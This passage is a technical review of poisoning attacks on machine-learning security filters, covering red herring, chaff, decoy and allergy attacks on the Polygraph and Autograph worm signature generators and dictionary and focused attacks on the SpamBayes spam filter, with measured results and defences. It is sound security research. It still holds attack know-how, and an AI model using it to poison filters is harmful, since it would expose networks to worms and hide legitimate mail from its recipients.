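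A strict cap therefore makes the attacker's task easier. Against a cap of 0.001 percent, features that occur together in one of 10,000 legitimate requests are common enough for the attack to work, and their rarity gives them much higher ratios. But a defender who noticed the problem could relax the cap to 0.1 percent and catch the worms again, while blocking only one legitimate request in 10,000. If the attacker used features found in 5 percent of requests, the defender would have to block far more legitimate requests to catch the worms.

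### How hard the condition is to meet

The attacker can't see the innocuous pool and has to guess how common the features are in it. Solving Theorem 5 for q gives the highest frequency at which the attack still works, β·w^(1/(α − βα)). With β at 0.3, the limits are:

| Frequency of necessary features (w) | 5 spurious features | 10 spurious features | 100 spurious features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.2% | 11.2% | 27.2% |
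| 1 in 100,000 | 1.1% | 5.8% | 25.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.6% | 4.2% | 24.6% |

Newsome and colleagues plotted these limits for values of w up to 1 in 1,000 and concluded that the attacker has a lot of room for error. That is clearly true with 100 features, but with five the attacker needs a fairly good estimate. It is hard to find 100 features that all occur together in the same requests, and Newsome and colleagues themselves considered low numbers the most practical.

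Measurements of real exploits suggest that the attack's difficulty varies. Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, found the Apache worm's address bytes in 7 of 100,459 harmless web flows. The worm's other necessary tokens are so common that they hardly affect the score. With address bytes at that frequency, the worm in the example would score about 3 million, compared with 60 million for the legitimate request, so the attack would work easily.

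An exploit for the DNS server BIND is a harder case. Its two necessary tokens occurred in 0.33 and 0.0023 percent of the harmless test flows. A naive Bayes learner multiplies these frequencies to get about 1 in 13 million. Each of ten spurious features would then have to occur in less than 2.9 percent of harmless traffic.

Suitable tokens are not scarce in web traffic. Perdisci and colleagues searched 5,000 flows for strings of 6 to 15 bytes that occurred in 5 to 20 percent of the flows and found about 300, including "Cache-Control" and the names of certain browser versions. This count doesn't show how many of the strings occur together, and most frequencies in that range are too high for an attack with only ten features.

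All of this evidence for the correlated outlier attack is mathematical. Newsome and colleagues ran the randomized red herring attack on Polygraph, but for the correlated outlier attack they only derived the conditions and plotted them. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues praised the analysis but objected that nobody had evaluated the attack against a real system. They also said that some of its assumptions don't fit SpamBayes, the email filter on which they tested a similar idea, because SpamBayes also uses words that count in a message's favour.

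A test could have exposed at least one complication, which is that the theorem uses expected frequencies but the learner has only the samples in its pool. If the pool holds ten worms, each spurious feature has about a 15 percent chance of appearing in fewer than two of them, in which case Polygraph ignores it. The legitimate request in the example outscores the worm by less than a factor of three, so if Polygraph ignores a feature or two, it could still produce a working signature. An attacker could prevent this by using more features or rarer ones.

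The conjunction learner is also a problem for the attacker, because each spurious feature is missing from 70 percent of worms and soon drops out of the conjunction signature, leaving a correct signature. Newsome and colleagues recommended in 2005 that a defender generate all of Polygraph's signature types and use whichever appeared to make the fewest errors, so the attacker would have to defeat both learners by adding red herrings to the worm as well. But a red herring that rarely occurs in harmless traffic raises the worm's Bayes score, which works against the correlated outlier attack. Perdisci and colleagues proposed choosing the red herrings from strings found in 80 to 100 percent of normal traffic, which barely affect the score.

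### Adding chaff

So far every sample in the suspicious pool has been a real worm. If the attacker can fool the initial classifier, the pool can also contain chaff, harmless samples built to mislead the learner. The attacker loses nothing if the filter blocks the chaff, so each piece can carry all the spurious features and none of the necessary ones. This makes the spurious features seem like stronger evidence of a worm and the necessary ones weaker evidence.

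Let N be the share of the suspicious pool that is chaff. A spurious feature is in all the chaff and in a fraction β of the worms, so its frequency in the pool is N + (1 − N)β. Call this b. The necessary features now occur in only 1 − N of the pool. Putting these values into the two scores gives Theorem 6:

(b/q)^(α − βα) ≥ (1 − N)/w, with q < b

When N is zero, this reduces to Theorem 5. For ten spurious features, three of them in each worm and each in 5 percent of innocuous samples, the attack works as long as the necessary features are at least this common in harmless traffic:

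| Chaff in the suspicious pool | Lowest workable frequency of necessary features |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 280,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1.35 million |
| 50% | 1 in 125 million |

At 50 percent chaff, b is 0.65 and each spurious feature has a ratio of 13 instead of 6. The attack then works even if the necessary features occur in only about 8 in a billion innocuous samples, so it works for the BIND exploit. Even 10 percent chaff is enough for the attack to succeed in the case that failed earlier, where the necessary features occurred in one in a million innocuous samples.

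At 50 percent chaff, the worms don't need to carry spurious features at all. With β = 0, each spurious feature has a ratio of 10, so a legitimate sample with all ten features scores 10 billion, while a worm scores only 1/(2w). The attack then works for w as low as 5 in 100 billion. At 10 percent chaff, the attack still depends mostly on the spurious features that the worms carry.

The theorem treats the necessary features as a single unit, but a naive Bayes learner multiplies a separate ratio for each token. Each necessary token that the chaff omits therefore lowers the worm's score separately, and the theorem understates the attack's effect when the chaff omits several. With 50 percent chaff and three omitted tokens, the score falls by a factor of eight instead of two. The paper also plots the condition for 90 percent chaff, but at that level Polygraph has already failed because the necessary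 tokens occur in only 10 percent of the suspicious pool, below the 20 percent that the learner requires.

Attacks with chaff have been measured, unlike the basic correlated outlier attack. In one test, Perdisci and colleagues used one crafted harmless flow per worm. The highest threshold they tested that still caught every worm also blocked 11.74 percent of the innocuous pool.

### Planting features in the innocuous pool

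An attacker can also poison the pool of innocuous traffic with samples that contain the worm's necessary features. Any signature that matches the worm then matches these samples too, so the learner may find no signature with an acceptable false positive rate.

Polygraph's use of old traffic is a defence against this because attackers can't plant the features an exploit will need until they know of the vulnerability. The traffic should therefore be older than the time between the attacker discovering the flaw and most vulnerable machines being patched. This period is fairly predictable if the software's makers find the flaw first, but it could be any length for a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw they don't yet know about. Older traffic may also lack content that has since become common, which the learner could mistake for a sign of a worm.

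The 2005 paper also proposed a defence where monitors at many sites each collect their own innocuous pool, so that an attacker would have to poison every pool.

Training on old traffic doesn't stop an attacker who plants spurious features instead of necessary ones. The attacker can invent a set of tokens and send harmless requests that contain all of them. When a usable vulnerability turns up months later, the attacker puts some of the tokens into each worm and carries out the correlated outlier attack. Every label can be correct, since the planted requests are harmless and only the worms are malicious. The attacker must keep sending the requests so that any period the defender uses will include some.

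Newsome and colleagues suggest choosing tokens that never occur in normal traffic, because the attacker can then estimate their frequency in the pool more accurately. By their formulas, very few planted requests would be enough. Suppose one request with three such tokens enters Polygraph's pool of 45,111 web flows, and each worm later carries one of the three. Each token has a ratio of about 15,000. If the worm's necessary features occur in 1 of 100,000 innocuous samples, the worm scores about 1.5 billion and the planted request about 3.4 trillion. Because the cap allows no false positives in a pool of this size, the threshold must exceed 3.4 trillion, so the filter misses every worm.

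Only the attacker sends requests with the invented tokens, so blocking them would harm nobody, and the defender does not really have to choose between false positives and false negatives. Polygraph's rule gives these requests the same weight as any other innocuous sample, but a person who examined the flows raising the threshold might recognise them and remove them from the pool.

Cavallaro and colleagues later proposed choosing innocuous flows from many different source addresses, so that one sender could not contribute too many. They didn't implement this in their prototype, and noted that an attacker could sometimes evade it by forging source addresses. Against a rule as strict as Polygraph's, an attacker might not need to forge addresses, since one flow from one address could be enough.

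## Planting harmless traffic among the worm samples

Polygraph's Bayes signatures had tolerated randomly chosen harmless traffic well when it was misfiled among the worm samples. Perdisci and colleagues tested how much harmless traffic an attacker would need to mislead the signature generator if the attacker wrote that traffic. One harmless sample per worm, making up half the pool, was often enough.

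The chaff has to reach the suspicious pool, which was easy with the monitors of the time. Some flagged any machine that scanned the network, and others treated all traffic to a honeypot, a machine that exists only to attract attacks, as suspicious. Under either rule, a worm could get chaff into the pool by sending each target a harmless flow along with the attack. An attacker could also get chaff flagged by monitors that looked for unusual byte frequencies, by giving it the same frequencies as the worm.

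### A decoy for every worm

Each decoy in this attack imitates one copy of the worm. The decoy has the same request format as that copy and some of the same random filler, but it lacks the bytes that the exploit needs, so it can't infect anything. Other copies and their decoys contain different filler.

Polygraph's clustering first merges the two flows whose shared tokens match the fewest innocuous flows. With two or more worms and their decoys in the pool, it has these options:

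| Pair | Shared content | Matches in innocuous traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Two worms | Request format and necessary bytes | A few |
| A worm and its own decoy | Request format and random filler | Almost certainly none |
| Any other pair | Request format | Too many |

Polygraph therefore pairs each worm with its own decoy. A signature for such a pair would require filler that no other worm contains, and a cluster of two is too small to get a signature anyway. Two pairs can't merge later, because their four flows have only the request format in common. Polygraph's designers chose a greedy algorithm, which takes the best merger at each step and never reverses one, because a more thorough search would have taken too long.

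The filler looks like better evidence than the necessary bytes because there is more of it. If each byte matches innocuous traffic by chance with probability p, a set of tokens totaling n bytes matches with probability p^n. The Apache worm in the experiments had only two distinctive bytes, both in the overwritten address, while each decoy shared ten bytes of filler with its worm.

The attack sometimes fails by chance. Two worms may share a short random string, and a signature containing both that string and the address bytes may match no innocuous flows either. Polygraph's selection rule then doesn't favor the decoy, and Perdisci and colleagues assumed that Polygraph would choose between the mergers at random.

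### Counting one string many times

These decoys would not mislead the Bayes learner, which doesn't use clusters. Each worm's filler also appears in too little of the suspicious pool to reach the learner's 20 percent minimum. An attacker could push the worm's necessary tokens below that minimum too by sending five decoys per worm, but Perdisci and colleagues found a method that needs only one or two.

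The attacker takes a string that is fairly common in legitimate traffic, such as "shockwave-flash", which occurred in about 12 percent of web requests in one paper's data. The decoys contain overlapping fragments of it, such as "shockwave" and "ockwave-f", and the worms contain none. The learner treats each fragment as a separate sign of a worm. A legitimate request with the whole string contains every fragment, so the learner counts the same text many times as evidence of a worm.

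A string of n bytes has n − m + 1 fragments of m bytes, so "shockwave-flash" has seven fragments of nine bytes. The learner also picked up shorter tokens where the fragments overlapped. In a signature from a pool with two decoys per worm, the address bytes scored 8.47 on Polygraph's logarithmic scale. Eleven of the tokens from "shockwave-flash" scored 0.8 to 1.7 each but 15.6 in total, so a legitimate request containing that string outscored the worm.

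Like the correlated outlier attack, this attack exploits the assumption that tokens occur independently. But the attacker no longer has to find many separate features that occur in the same requests, because fragments of one string occur wherever the string does. The fragments also don't interfere with the attack on clustering. Polygraph still doesn't merge the decoys with each other, because a signature made of strings this common would match too much legitimate traffic.

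### How often the attack worked

Polygraph's software was not public, so Perdisci and colleagues wrote their own version from the published description. They recorded web requests on an academic network in late 2004 and used 100,459 flows as the innocuous pool and another 217,164 to test for false positives. Their simulated worms used the Apache exploit, with a fixed request format, two fixed address bytes and random content everywhere else. They tested for false negatives on 100 of these worms.

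In their most successful test against the Bayes learner, catching every worm meant blocking 11.74 percent of the innocuous pool. The suspicious pool held ten worms and ten decoys containing fragments of "Firefox/0.10.1" and "shockwave-flash", and any threshold above 9.5 missed every worm. No threshold gave a useful compromise, because the worms all had the same few meaningful tokens and so scored nearly the same.

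A defender who generates all of Polygraph's signature types needs only one of them to work. Perdisci and colleagues therefore ran the full attack repeatedly, with five worms in each pool and two different pairs of common strings. They counted a Bayes signature as useless if catching the worm meant blocking more than 1 percent of the innocuous pool. The other two types, conjunction signatures and token-subsequence signatures, which also check the order of the tokens, failed if they didn't match the worm. The attack defeated the signatures in these shares of runs:

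| Signature type | First pair, 1 decoy per worm | First pair, 2 decoys | Second pair, 1 decoy | Second pair, 2 decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 73.3% | 88.9% | 65% | 95% |
| Token-subsequence | 60.0% | 73.3% | 40% | 90% |
| Bayes | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| All three together | 44.4% | 62.2% | 20% | 85% |

Polygraph still produced at least one useful signature in more than half of the runs with one decoy per worm, but it usually produced none with two. The percentages are uncertain because each setting had 45 runs with the first pair of strings and only 20 with the second. The 20 percent figure, for example, represents four runs.

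With two decoys per worm, decoys make up two thirds of the pool, less than the 80 percent of ordinary noise that Polygraph had tolerated. The clustering can separate out random harmless flows because they have little in common with any particular worm, but a decoy contains exactly what makes the algorithm choose the wrong merger. A learner that does well in tests with random noise can handle accidental labelling errors, but it may still fail when an attacker chooses the errors.

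Perdisci and colleagues considered two countermeasures. A defender could filter out flows with suspicious fragments, but there are too many possible strings to look for. Besides those in web traffic, they found 29 in one type of traffic for NETBIOS, a protocol that many Windows worms used, and 58 in another. The learner could instead count each byte of a flow towards only one token. This would stop the multiplication, but an attacker could still use several strings without overlapping fragments, though this would probably cause fewer false positives.

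LISABETH, a signature generator by Cavallaro and colleagues, replaces the greedy search with one that keeps every combination of tokens that covers enough of the suspicious pool and matches few enough innocuous flows. Harmless flows planted in the pool can add signatures to this collection but can't displace the correct one. In tests with such flows, LISABETH found a correct signature for each worm, along with a few unwanted signatures made only of tokens from the harmless flows. The average false positive rate was about 0.1 percent, so the researchers considered the extra signatures a minor problem. But they allowed a signature to match up to 1.875 percent of innocuous traffic, and an attacker may want the filter to block some of that traffic.

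### Making the filter block legitimate requests

An attacker can cause false positives without using a worm. *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) showed this on Autograph, a worm signature generator that Kim and Karp designed before Polygraph existed. If a machine tried to reach many addresses that didn't respond, Autograph classified it as a scanner and put its later successful connections into the suspicious pool. It then divided these flows into blocks and used the most frequent blocks as signatures.

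In an allergy attack, the attacker first gets a machine classified as a scanner and then uses it to send ordinary requests for a page on the protected network. Autograph learns part of the request as a signature, and the filter blocks everyone who requests that page. This is a causative availability attack, and it can be targeted, since the attacker can block a single page and leave the rest of the site reachable.

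To guard against accidental false positives, Autograph kept a blacklist of blocks from normal traffic that it would not use as signatures. Chung and Mok blacklisted the blocks from their three target requests and from requests for five related pages. The attack still worked because they sent only parts of each request, which made Autograph divide the text at different points. The resulting blocks were not on the blacklist but still occurred in the complete request.

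Chung and Mok recorded traffic from two attacking machines to web pages at the University of Texas and fed it to Autograph offline. With blocks of 80 to 160 bytes, one round of the attack was very likely to succeed at all reasonable settings. The test left out other suspicious traffic, which would have made the attackers' blocks less likely to become signatures. Chung and Mok argued that an attacker could overcome this by using more machines. The signatures mostly blocked requests from Internet Explorer, so an attacker would have to repeat the attack for each popular browser.

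One defence is to check every new signature against a corpus of normal traffic and reject those that match too much of it. Chung and Mok (2007), in *Advanced Allergy Attacks*, found that this fails when the attacker targets content that isn't in the corpus yet. News sites, for example, often put the date in a page's address. A signature containing next Tuesday's date matches almost nothing in the corpus, so it passes the check and starts blocking new pages on Tuesday.

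They estimated the damage by mapping the links on CNN's website for about three weeks in early 2007 and modelling a visitor who starts at the front page and follows links at random. Before that date, the visitor's chance of reaching a page that the signature would block was below 0.00015 percent. On the day, the chance was more than 6 percent by nine in the morning and could reach 20 percent by noon on a weekday.

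An old corpus makes the attack more powerful because the attacker can also target every date since the defender collected it. Against a week-old corpus, seven signatures would have immediately given the visitor a 25 to 30 percent chance of reaching a blocked page. Using month-old traffic instead of fresh traffic therefore reduces the risk of poisoning in the innocuous pool but makes the defender more vulnerable to allergy attacks.

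These figures come from a model of browsing, and no real filter blocked any pages. Chung and Mok concluded that the fundamental problem was learners that extract bytes from suspicious traffic regardless of whether those bytes have anything to do with an attack, rather than the lack of a corpus check.

### Labels from watching the program run

Decoys and allergy attacks work only if the monitor labels harmless traffic as malicious. Taint analysis, the method behind TaintCheck, prevents this by observing what the traffic does to a running program. The monitor marks all data from the network as tainted, along with anything the program copies or computes from it. If the program is about to take the address of its next instruction from tainted data, an outsider is probably taking control, and the monitor labels the flow malicious. Decoys and ordinary web page requests contain no working exploit,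 so they don't get this label.

This kind of accuracy takes more time and computing resources. TaintCheck caused a slowdown, and Chung and Mok noted that a network with both Windows and Linux machines would need at least two different detectors. They also expected such systems to take longer to generate signatures and to be too demanding for some older machines.

Perdisci and colleagues excluded these monitors from their study for another reason. They wrote that methods for detecting injected code at run time worked mainly against worms that attack applications, such as CodeRed, and not against those that attack the operating system, such as Sasser. They reported no test of this claim, which concerns the tools available in 2006. They still thought that filtering out decoys reliably would require monitors that analyze what traffic does, and they proposed combining observations from several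 of them, on individual machines and on the network.

Even perfect labels don't stop red herring attacks, because a label applies to the whole flow, including its spurious features. To stop them, the signature has to depend on something the exploit requires.

### Signatures based on the exploit

Many exploits work by overflowing a buffer, a fixed amount of memory that a program reserves for part of a request. The attacker can change the bytes in that part but can't make it shorter than the buffer. *Thwarting Zero-Day Polymorphic Worms With Network-Level Length-Based Signature Generation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2010) describes LESG, a system that uses this constraint. Each LESG signature consists of a field and a length. One of the file servers in the study, for example, had a flaw that an attacker could exploit only with a user name longer than 228 bytes, so a filter can block any request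 whose user name exceeds a suitable limit.

LESG learns from network traffic alone, without running the vulnerable program. It looks for fields that are unusually long in the suspicious pool compared with the innocuous pool, chooses a length limit for each, and keeps a small set of signatures that covers the suspicious pool with few false positives. Chaff can still mislead it with long values in other fields, but a flow whose vulnerable field is long enough to overflow the buffer is no longer harmless chaff.

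Wang and colleagues proved limits on the damage from chaff. At their settings, with 90 percent chaff, LESG would miss at most 10 percent of worms and block at most 1.8 percent of legitimate flows. They then simulated an attack on DNS servers by a worm whose author knew all of LESG's settings and had a sample of normal traffic. At 90 percent chaff, LESG missed 6.3 percent of worms and blocked 0.14 percent of legitimate flows. It did much better than Polygraph had with 50 percent chaff, although its false positive rate was still 140 times Polygraph's cap. They estimated that this much chaff would also make the worm spread at least ten times more slowly.

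The guarantee assumes that normal requests rarely fill the vulnerable buffer and that the attacker can't change the lengths of fields in normal traffic. It also covers only buffer overflows. Wang and colleagues checked a random selection of reported overflow flaws. Of the 83 on which they reached a conclusion, only 4 had no accurate length signature. They argued that red herrings would be difficult because long fields are harder to add than short tokens, and that allergy attacks aimed at future content would fail because field lengths change little over time. They didn't test either claim. LESG also has to divide each message into fields, which general-purpose software of the time could do at 50 to 200 megabits per second.

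In *SAS*, Kong, Jhi and colleagues looked for the machine instructions that a worm uses to decrypt itself. Their system extracts sequences of instructions from each suspicious flow and discards instructions that make no sense in a program, such as one that uses a value that was never set. From the rest, it builds a statistical model of four activities: jumping to another place in the code, looping, decrypting, and finding the code's own location in memory. The filter blocks flows that fit the model closely enough.

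They compared SAS with Polygraph and Hamsa on 400 worms and 400 decoys, which they built largely by the method of Perdisci and colleagues. Polygraph and Hamsa missed more than 20 percent of new worms, while the decoys had no effect on SAS. A further test used worms from three disguising tools and included ordinary harmless traffic in the suspicious pool. SAS missed 0.40 to 0.55 percent of these worms and blocked less than 0.08 percent of normal messages. Training took 23 to 31 seconds per tool, and the filter processed only 10 to 14 megabits per second.

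The comparison with decoys favours SAS, because the decoys were designed to mislead learners like Polygraph. They consisted mostly of rearranged bytes, which rarely form meaningful instructions, so SAS could discard them. An attacker who knew how SAS worked could fill the decoys with code that decrypts something harmless, but Kong and colleagues did not test this. They acknowledged that SAS may fail to produce good signatures if a worm's code is disguised well enough, and that double encryption could evade it.

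## Experiments on the SpamBayes spam filter

A spammer can poison a filter's training data just by sending spam, whereas a worm author has to fool a monitor to get chaff into the suspicious pool. People who wrote and sold spam filters had been arguing about this problem for years by 2008, when Nelson and colleagues measured how much damage it could do to SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter.

### The dispute over "Bayesian poisoning"

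The term "Bayesian poisoning" covered both padding spam with harmless words to get it delivered and corrupting what a filter learns. John Graham-Cumming of POPFile, another open-source filter project, presented two attacks of the first kind at a 2004 conference. One added random words to a spam message, and only 0.04 percent of the modified messages got through. The other sent a single user 10,000 spam messages, each with different random words and a remote image that let the sender detect whether the message had arrived. A second Bayesian filter, trained on the results, identified a small set of words that would get spam past POPFile. The second attack worked, but users could prevent it by turning off remote images.

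Graham-Cumming noticed in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) that opinions on whether poisoning works depended on the kind of filter people had. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold non-Bayesian filters, said that it worked, while Process Software and the programmer Paul Graham, whose filters were Bayesian, said that it didn't. Graham argued that the most innocent words, such as the names of friends and terms from work, are different for each recipient and that spammers can't find out what they are. Skip Montanaro of SpamBayes wrote in *spam classification breaker* (2004) that an attacker could get around this by taking the words from a person's web pages and public mailing list posts.

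Attacks on training data also date from 2004, four years before the date NIST gives for the first poisoning of spam filters. Henry Stern, Justin Mason and Michael Shepherd of Dalhousie University added common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. The share of messages classified as spam that really were spam fell from 84 to 67 percent in one test and from 94 to 84 percent in another.

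Graham-Cumming tried to lower the scores of spam words by sending a filter messages that each contained one random eight-letter word. The filter in this test estimated how common each word was among all spam messages, so every additional spam message without a given word lowered that word's score. It took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 ordinary spam messages delivered, and the filter also became slightly better at recognising legitimate mail. Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was real, "but either impractical or defeatable".

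Five months later, in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) described a method that took much less effort. POPFile counted every repetition of a word, so they padded three spam messages with "thanks", "next" and "end", 1,000 times each, and POPFile delivered them. When they marked the messages as spam to correct the filter, POPFile learned to treat these words as signs of spam. It then blocked a friendly note that contained all three. They had chosen the words to match that note, but a spammer who sent hundreds of such messages could choose suitable words by chance.

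### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes records only whether a token is present, so repeating a word gains the attacker nothing. Its tokens include words, parts of web addresses and elements of the email's header, which contains details such as the sender and the route the message took. The filter learns from messages labelled spam or ham, meaning legitimate email. It first gives each token a raw score:

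raw score = share of spam containing the token / (share of spam containing it + share of ham containing it)

A token that occurs only in ham has a raw score of 0, and one that occurs only in spam has a raw score of 1. With a rare token, this could be a coincidence, so SpamBayes pulls the score towards a neutral value x:

token score = (s·x + n·raw score) / (s + n)

Here n is the number of training messages that contain the token, and s is the weight given to the neutral value x. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) gives defaults of x = 0.5 and s = 1. A token that occurs in one spam message and nowhere else therefore scores 0.75 instead of 1.

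To classify a new message, SpamBayes ignores tokens that score between 0.4 and 0.6 and uses at most 150 of the others, choosing those furthest from 0.5. It combines their scores with Fisher's method, a standard way of combining independent statistical tests. If f stands for the score of each token and m for the number of tokens used, the calculation is:

S = 1 − C(−2·Σ ln f)

H = 1 − C(−2·Σ ln(1 − f))

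message score = (1 + S − H) / 2

C is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. S is the probability that m random scores would have a smaller product than the message's scores, so it is close to 1 when most tokens suggest spam. H is calculated the same way with 1 − f in place of f, and it is close to 1 when most tokens suggest ham.

By default, SpamBayes labels a message ham if it scores 0.15 or less, spam if it scores above 0.9, and unsure otherwise. Some email programs put unsure messages in a separate folder and others leave them in the inbox. Nelson and colleagues considered ham labelled unsure nearly as bad as ham labelled spam, because a user who has to search through a large unsure folder gains little from the filter.

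### Why rare words do the damage

Suppose SpamBayes has trained on 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages. One word, perhaps a customer's name, occurs in 5 ham messages and no spam, so its raw score is 0. An attacker then sends 101 messages containing the name, and the filter trains on them as spam. The name now occurs in 1.98 percent of spam (101 of 5,101 messages) and 0.1 percent of ham, which raises its score to about 0.95.

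A common word is much harder to move, as the smoothed scores show:

| Word's occurrences in the original training mail | Score before the attack | Score after 101 attack messages |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ham, 50 spam | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 5 ham, no spam | 0.08 | 0.95 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.995 |

The two words that occur in ham start with almost the same score, but the common word's score is based on far more messages. The attacker would need about 500 messages to raise that score to 0.5, while 5 would be enough for the customer's name. A single attack message raises the score of a word that is new to the filter from 0.5, where SpamBayes ignores it, to 0.75, where it counts as evidence of spam.

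These changes can reverse the classification of a whole message. For example, a legitimate email in which SpamBayes uses ten tokens, each with a score of about 0.09, has a message score close to 0. If seven of the tokens are common words that rise to 0.23 and three are rare words that rise to 0.95, the message score becomes 0.52 and SpamBayes classifies the email as unsure. With four common words and six rare ones, the message score is 0.95 and SpamBayes classifies the email as spam.

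The damage therefore comes mainly through rare legitimate words. But Nelson notes that the words that are easiest to poison are also the least likely to appear in any particular future message. An attacker who doesn't know which rare words the victim's mail will contain has to poison a great many of them.

### What the attacker can send

Nelson and colleagues' main premise was that the attacker can send emails that the victim's filter will train on, which they called the contamination assumption. They imagined an organisation that retrains SpamBayes regularly, for example every week, on all the mail its staff receive. They restricted the attack by assuming that the attacker can write anything in the body of a message but can't choose its header, and that the filter always trains on attack messages as spam.

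The second restriction makes the attacks delusive, since spam is the correct label for the attack messages. A hand-written rule that recognises these messages as spam doesn't help, because the attacker wants them in the suspicious pool.

The assumption is less likely to hold if the victim retrains only on the filter's mistakes. The attack messages would then have to get past the current filter before they could do harm. Nelson and colleagues thought an attacker might manage this, but they didn't test it.

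The experiments also assumed that nobody inspects the training mail and removes attack messages. Barreno (2008) defended this assumption in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, arguing that hardly any users could tell whether a particular spam message would damage their filter. That is plausible for a message of ordinary length, but some of the attack messages in these experiments contained more than 90,000 different words. By Guillion and Graham-Cumming's estimate of 58 kilobytes per 10,000 words, each would be about half a megabyte, and an administrator who sorted the training mail by size would notice them immediately.

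### Why extra words almost never hurt the attacker

The attack messages were so long because an attacker gains nothing by leaving words out when targeting SpamBayes. For a fixed number of attack messages, adding a word doesn't change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score generally raises the score of every future message that contains it. The best attack message therefore contains every possible token if the attacker knows nothing about the victim's mail. An attacker who knows exactly which email to block needs only the words in that email, though extra words don't weaken the attack.

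The 2008 paper states this without exceptions, but Nelson later found two. One arises because SpamBayes calculates raw scores as if ham and spam were equally common. If spam greatly outnumbers ham, a word can end up with a lower score when the attack includes it than when the attack omits it. With default settings and a single attack message, this requires more than seven times as much spam as ham, and the required ratio rises with the number of attack messages. None of the experiments came close to that ratio.

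The other exception comes from the rule that SpamBayes ignores tokens with scores near 0.5. A message with only two usable tokens, which score 0.02 and 0.39, scores 0.07 because the second token is such weak evidence of ham that it dilutes the first. If an attack raises the second token's score to 0.45, SpamBayes stops using that token and the message score falls to 0.02. The effect shrinks quickly as the number of other tokens grows, so an attacker can usually ignore it.

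### The dictionary attack

The dictionary attack is an indiscriminate availability attack, in which every attack message contains a whole list of words. Nelson and colleagues tried three lists. The first, which simulated the ideal attack, contained every token that could occur. The second contained the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of postings from Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. The third was the 98,568-word English dictionary of the spelling checker Aspell.

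The researchers took their email from a collection prepared for the 2005 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of research competitions. The collection contained 39,399 ham messages, based on the emails of the energy company Enron, and 52,790 spam messages. They drew 10,000 of these messages, half of them spam, to form an inbox. They divided the inbox into ten parts, trained the filter on nine parts plus the attack messages, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test set.

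At a contamination share of 1 percent, or 101 attack messages, the Usenet list caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36 percent of ham as spam or unsure. Nelson later repeated the experiment, added a shorter Usenet list and obtained these results at the same share:

| Word list | Number of words | Ham misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible token | No limit | 96% |
| Usenet, long list | 90,000 | 37% |
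| Usenet, short list | 25,000 | 19% |
| Aspell dictionary | 98,568 | 18% |

The dictionary is the longest of the three real lists but did the least damage. Only about 16,100 of its words occur in the TREC emails, compared with about 26,600 from the long Usenet list, which includes slang and common misspellings. The short Usenet list did slightly more damage than the dictionary with a quarter as many words.

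The 1 percent figure understates how much material the attacker has to supply. At a share of 2 percent, the messages with the long Usenet list held 6.4 times as many tokens as the original inbox, and those with the dictionary held 7 times as many. Even at 1 percent, they would have held more than three times as many. An average message in the inbox had fewer than 300 tokens, so each Usenet attack message was more than 300 times as long. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged this imbalance but argued that the number of messages is easier to notice than the number of tokens.

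Most of these results combine ham labelled spam with ham labelled unsure. Nelson reported the two separately for smaller inboxes of about 1,000 messages, as the baseline for testing a defence. Without an attack, SpamBayes labelled practically no ham as spam and 2.5 percent as unsure. When attack emails containing the long Usenet list made up 1 percent of the training messages, it labelled 24 percent as spam and 29 percent as unsure. The attack did more damage than in the larger inbox, perhaps because the smaller training set contained fewer of the victim's words.

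The same attack raised the share of spam that SpamBayes labelled correctly from 80 to 99 percent, because it made almost all mail look more like spam. A spammer would gain only if the victim became frustrated enough to switch off the filter or start searching through the spam folder. Nelson and colleagues expected this to happen, and it is hard to imagine anyone keeping a filter that hides a quarter of their legitimate mail. But their experiments involved no users and measured only how the filter classified mail.

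The idea resembles the correlated outlier attack on worm detectors, but Nelson and colleagues ran theirs on a working filter with real email.

### The focused attack

A focused attack targets one email or one type of email. In an example from Nelson and colleagues, a company wants to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid, so it sends the customer spam that mentions the rival's name, products and employees. Once the filter has trained on this spam, it may block the bid. If bids follow a standard template, the attacker can guess more of the bid's words.

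In the 2008 experiments, the inbox held 5,000 messages and the targets were 20 randomly chosen ham messages. The attacker had a fixed probability of guessing each word of the target correctly, and put the correct guesses into every attack message, under a header copied from real spam. With 300 attack messages and a 30 percent chance of guessing each word, the filter's classification changed for 60 percent of the targets. The paper describes 300 messages as 16 percent of the original training mail, but 300 is 6 percent of 5,000.

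Smaller attacks were less reliable. When the attacker used 100 attack messages and had a 50 percent chance of guessing each word, SpamBayes misclassified the target 32 percent of the time.

Later versions of the experiment found a much stronger effect. Barreno and Nelson both reported tests with inboxes of 10,000 messages and 200 trials. When the attacker knew half of the target's words, a 1 percent share was enough to misclassify more than 90 percent of the targets. Nelson had changed the design so that the attacker knew an exact proportion of each target's words instead of guessing each one separately, and every target had more than 100 tokens. Nelson considered the new results more accurate but didn't report how much each change contributed. If leaving out short messages made most of the difference, the attack would threaten long messages, such as a detailed bid, more than short replies.

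The attacker's knowledge also determines whether the target ends up as unsure or as spam. Nelson's tests on inboxes of about 1,000 messages, with a 1 percent contamination share and 35 targets, show this clearly:

| Share of the target's tokens known | Still labelled ham | Labelled unsure | Labelled spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| 50% | 6% | 71% | 23% |
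| 90% | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| 100% | 0% | 14% | 86% |

An attacker who knows 30 percent of the words in a target email can change the filter's verdict on most targets, but only about one target in 20 is labelled spam. If the victim's email program leaves unsure messages in the inbox, the victim will probably still read the bid. To hide the bid reliably, the attacker needs to know most of its words.

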